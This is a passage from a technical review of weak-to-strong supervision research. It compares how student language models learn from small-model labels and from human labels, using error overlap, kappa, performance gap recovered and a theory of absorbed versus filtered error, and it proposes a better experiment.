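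Goel and colleagues found that student models improved more on tasks where the supervisor's mistakes were less like their own. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Much of this arises because a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is much more accurate than it is, and such a supervisor also tends to give different answers. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement, a modest effect. They note that they haven't shown the effect is causal, because they couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

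The average accuracies show where the improvement came from.

| Model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on reference labels | 86.3% |
| Student that also kept everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The last row is hypothetical. It exceeds the usual ceiling because supervisors were right on some items that students got wrong even after training on reference labels. Students trained on weak labels got 42.2% of those items right, and Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. This may overstate the supervisor's contribution, since a second student trained on the same reference labels would probably also get some of them right by luck. These items make up only about 3% of the total, so they contributed little more than 1 percentage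 point to the students' accuracy.

A larger contribution came from the items that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on reference labels got right, about 10% of the total. Students trained on weak labels got 71.9% of these right. The other 28.1% roughly measures how often the supervisor's errors made students miss items they would have got right with better labels.

None of the supervisors in the study were people. As earlier sections showed, a person's mistakes usually resemble a model's less than another model's mistakes do. If this holds for human supervisors, a student might learn more from a person than from an equally accurate model. But a student may also imitate a person's mistakes more easily, and so learn less. Experiments with small models could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well human supervision works, and these results don't show which.

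### The part of an error that a student absorbs

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why equally accurate supervisors can train different students. Suppose a student can learn only straight-line relationships. If a supervisor's labels scatter above and below the true line, the student's line will run through the middle of them, removing most of the error. But if the labels follow a line with the wrong slope, the student will learn that slope.

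Their theorem makes this exact for students that learn in a linear way and are scored by squared error. Any supervisor's error splits into a part the student can represent, and so absorbs, and a part it filters out. In the simplest case:

supervisor's error = absorbed part + filtered part

student's error = absorbed part + error the student would make with correct labels

The student does better than its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the error it would make if trained on correct labels. The paper's example has two situations, and the supervisors' average error is 5 in each.

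| Squared error | Student filters out most of it | Student absorbs most of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Filtered part | 4 | 1 |
| Absorbed part | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with weak labels | 3 | 6 |

In one situation the student improves on its supervisors by 2, and in the other it does worse than they do by 1.

Li and Cai also prove that knowing all the correlations between supervisors' errors is not enough to determine how good a student they will train. With the numbers above, and a student whose representation has enough dimensions, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7. Researchers could therefore know exactly how a person's errors correlate with a small model's and still not know which of them would be the better teacher.

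Collecting more weak labels wouldn't show which supervisor deserves more weight. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors give exactly the same labels, but the supervisor that deserves more weight in one deserves less in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels. With only two supervisors, just one number is unknown, so a small sample of correct labels may be enough.

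The proofs don't cover the usual way of training a language model, which changes the whole network and is not linear, and the paper's experiments all use simulated data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like this. Still, the theorem fits the 2023 experiments with language models, where equally accurate labels gave very different results depending on how easily the student could learn the errors.

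### What item overlap can and cannot show

The overlap between two supervisors' mistakes is a poor guide to how well a student trained on either one will perform. Suppose a person and a small model each mislabel 200 of 1,000 items with two possible labels, and both make their mistakes at random. They will share about 40 errors, which gives a kappa of about 0. A student can't learn either set of errors, so with enough data it will do equally well with either supervisor.

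Suppose instead that the person and the model share 80 of the 200 errors each makes. They are then both right or both wrong on 760 items, compared with 680 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.25. Suppose 150 of the person's errors follow a pattern the student can learn, such as a misread guideline, but only 50 of the model's do. A student that learns those errors and makes no others will reach 85% accuracy with the person's labels and 95% with the model's. With a ceiling of 100%, PGR is 0.25 for the person and 0.75 for the model. Both the overlap in errors and the difference between the students are larger than in the first case.

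If there are only two possible labels and two supervisors make almost all the same errors, the students trained on their labels should be similar. A kappa of 1 then means that the supervisors gave identical labels, so training on either set will give the same student apart from random variation. If each supervisor makes 200 errors on 1,000 items and they share 190, their labels differ on only 20 items, and a large difference between the students would be surprising. With more than two labels, even a kappa of 1 isn't enough to conclude that the students will be similar, because the supervisors may have given different wrong answers to the same items.

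Real people and models are far from this point. In Shi and colleagues' study of safety-related tasks, either the people or Sonnet were wrong on 28% of items, but not both. A student model could therefore learn quite different things from the two sets of labels.

Error overlap is the right measure for deciding whether a person could catch a model's mistakes, because that depends only on which items each gets wrong. It can't show how well a student trained on either one's labels would perform, because that also depends on the student. When Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt, performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to almost zero, even though the labels had exactly the same errors as in the original experiment.

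A more useful measurement for training would be how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes on new items. The student would have made some of these mistakes anyway, so researchers should compare it with a copy trained on reference labels. If students repeat a person's mistakes and a small model's mistakes at similar rates, that would support the stand-in assumption better than a high kappa would.

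### The same student with human and model labels

The most direct test is to train one student on human labels and again on a small model's labels of the same items. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, did this with a public collection of conversations. Each item was a pair of chatbot replies, and crowdworkers had marked the one they found more helpful and harmless. The experiment had three steps:

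1. Train OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on part of the human labels.
2. Have OPT-125M label the remaining pairs.
3. Train each student twice on those remaining pairs, once with the human labels and once with OPT-125M's. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one.

The seven students had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. Tao and Li scored the students' replies with a separate reward model, which rates the quality of text. Students trained on OPT-125M's labels scored about as well as those trained on human labels, or better. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 compare the two versions of five students on 100 prompts, and each version won about half the time. Results were similar on summarizing Reddit posts. Using larger models as supervisors made little difference.

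The two sets of labels agreed on only 60.6% of pairs. When they disagreed, the reward model favored OPT-125M's choice in 44.3% of cases and the human choice in the rest. If the reward model's preference counts as the reference label, kappa is at most about 0.21, whatever the two accuracies were. The two supervisors' errors therefore had little in common, but the students trained on their labels scored about the same, as in the example with random errors.

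But the scoring may not be sensitive enough to distinguish good labels from bad ones. Tao and Li also trained a student only on the pairs where OPT-125M's label contradicted the crowdworkers'. Judged by the reward model, more than half of OPT-125M's labels on these pairs were wrong. Yet the student's score rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 when it trained on all of OPT-125M's labels. This is probably because the untrained student scored only about 2.2, while even the replies that people rejected averaged 4.2, so a student could have improved a lot by learning to imitate either reply in a pair.

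OPT-125M had learned the task from the same crowdworkers' labels, so it may have picked up some of their habits. Weak-to-strong experiments normally create a supervisor this way, but it makes the comparison less informative about a small model that has never seen human labels for the task. No people judged the students' final replies.

The preference task in the study by Burns and colleagues suggests the opposite. Its reference labels were human preferences, so its low PGR, about 10%, effectively compares training on a small model's labels with training on people's. However, students were scored on how well they predicted human preferences, which favors students trained on such preferences. Tao and Li object that these preferences are too noisy to be a good standard. Which supervisor looks better evidently depends on the scoring, and neither study had known correct answers to check students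 against.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of training labels, none of them a small supervisor. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 2,000 pairs of replies to judge which reply in a pair was better. Its accuracy was 65.5% with human labels, 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o, and 68.0% with labels it had produced itself by searching for answers that fit together and don't contradict one another. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of four people, but each human training label came from only one person, so individual slips may explain some of the human labels' disadvantage.

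In a larger test, the researchers used a version of Claude 4 Sonnet to train two chatbots, one with feedback based on the model's own labels and the other on high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the chatbot trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Similar averages can therefore hide differences in what chatbots learn from human and model labels.

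One of Wen and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the finding that random errors do little harm. The model did substantially better with its own labels than with equally accurate labels containing random errors. But the labels in this test were examples in a prompt, which holds far fewer examples than a training set (about 160 in the preference task), and random errors are harmless only if the student has enough data for them to cancel out. The model's own errors may also fall mostly on items it would get wrong even with correct labels, in which case they do little harm.

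Wen and colleagues also ran a small test in which people were less capable than the model. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while the model reached about 80% with either correct labels or its own. It did not reach that accuracy with human labels. But there were only 48 labeled examples, and the human labels were 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing. The researchers didn't try equally inaccurate labels from a small model, so it isn't clear whether the problem was the kind of mistakes people made or the number of them.

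None of these studies tests the claim behind the stand-in argument, that a training method that works with a small model's labels also works with people's. A better experiment would use a task that many people get wrong but whose answers experts can verify, such as answering difficult science questions. Researchers would collect labels from people and from a small model with similar accuracy, and make a third set by flipping correct labels at random. They would then train the same student on each set, in the ordinary way and with methods such as the confidence loss. If the same methods helped by similar amounts with human and small-model labels, the small model would be a reasonable stand-in for that task, even if its mistakes fell on different items.
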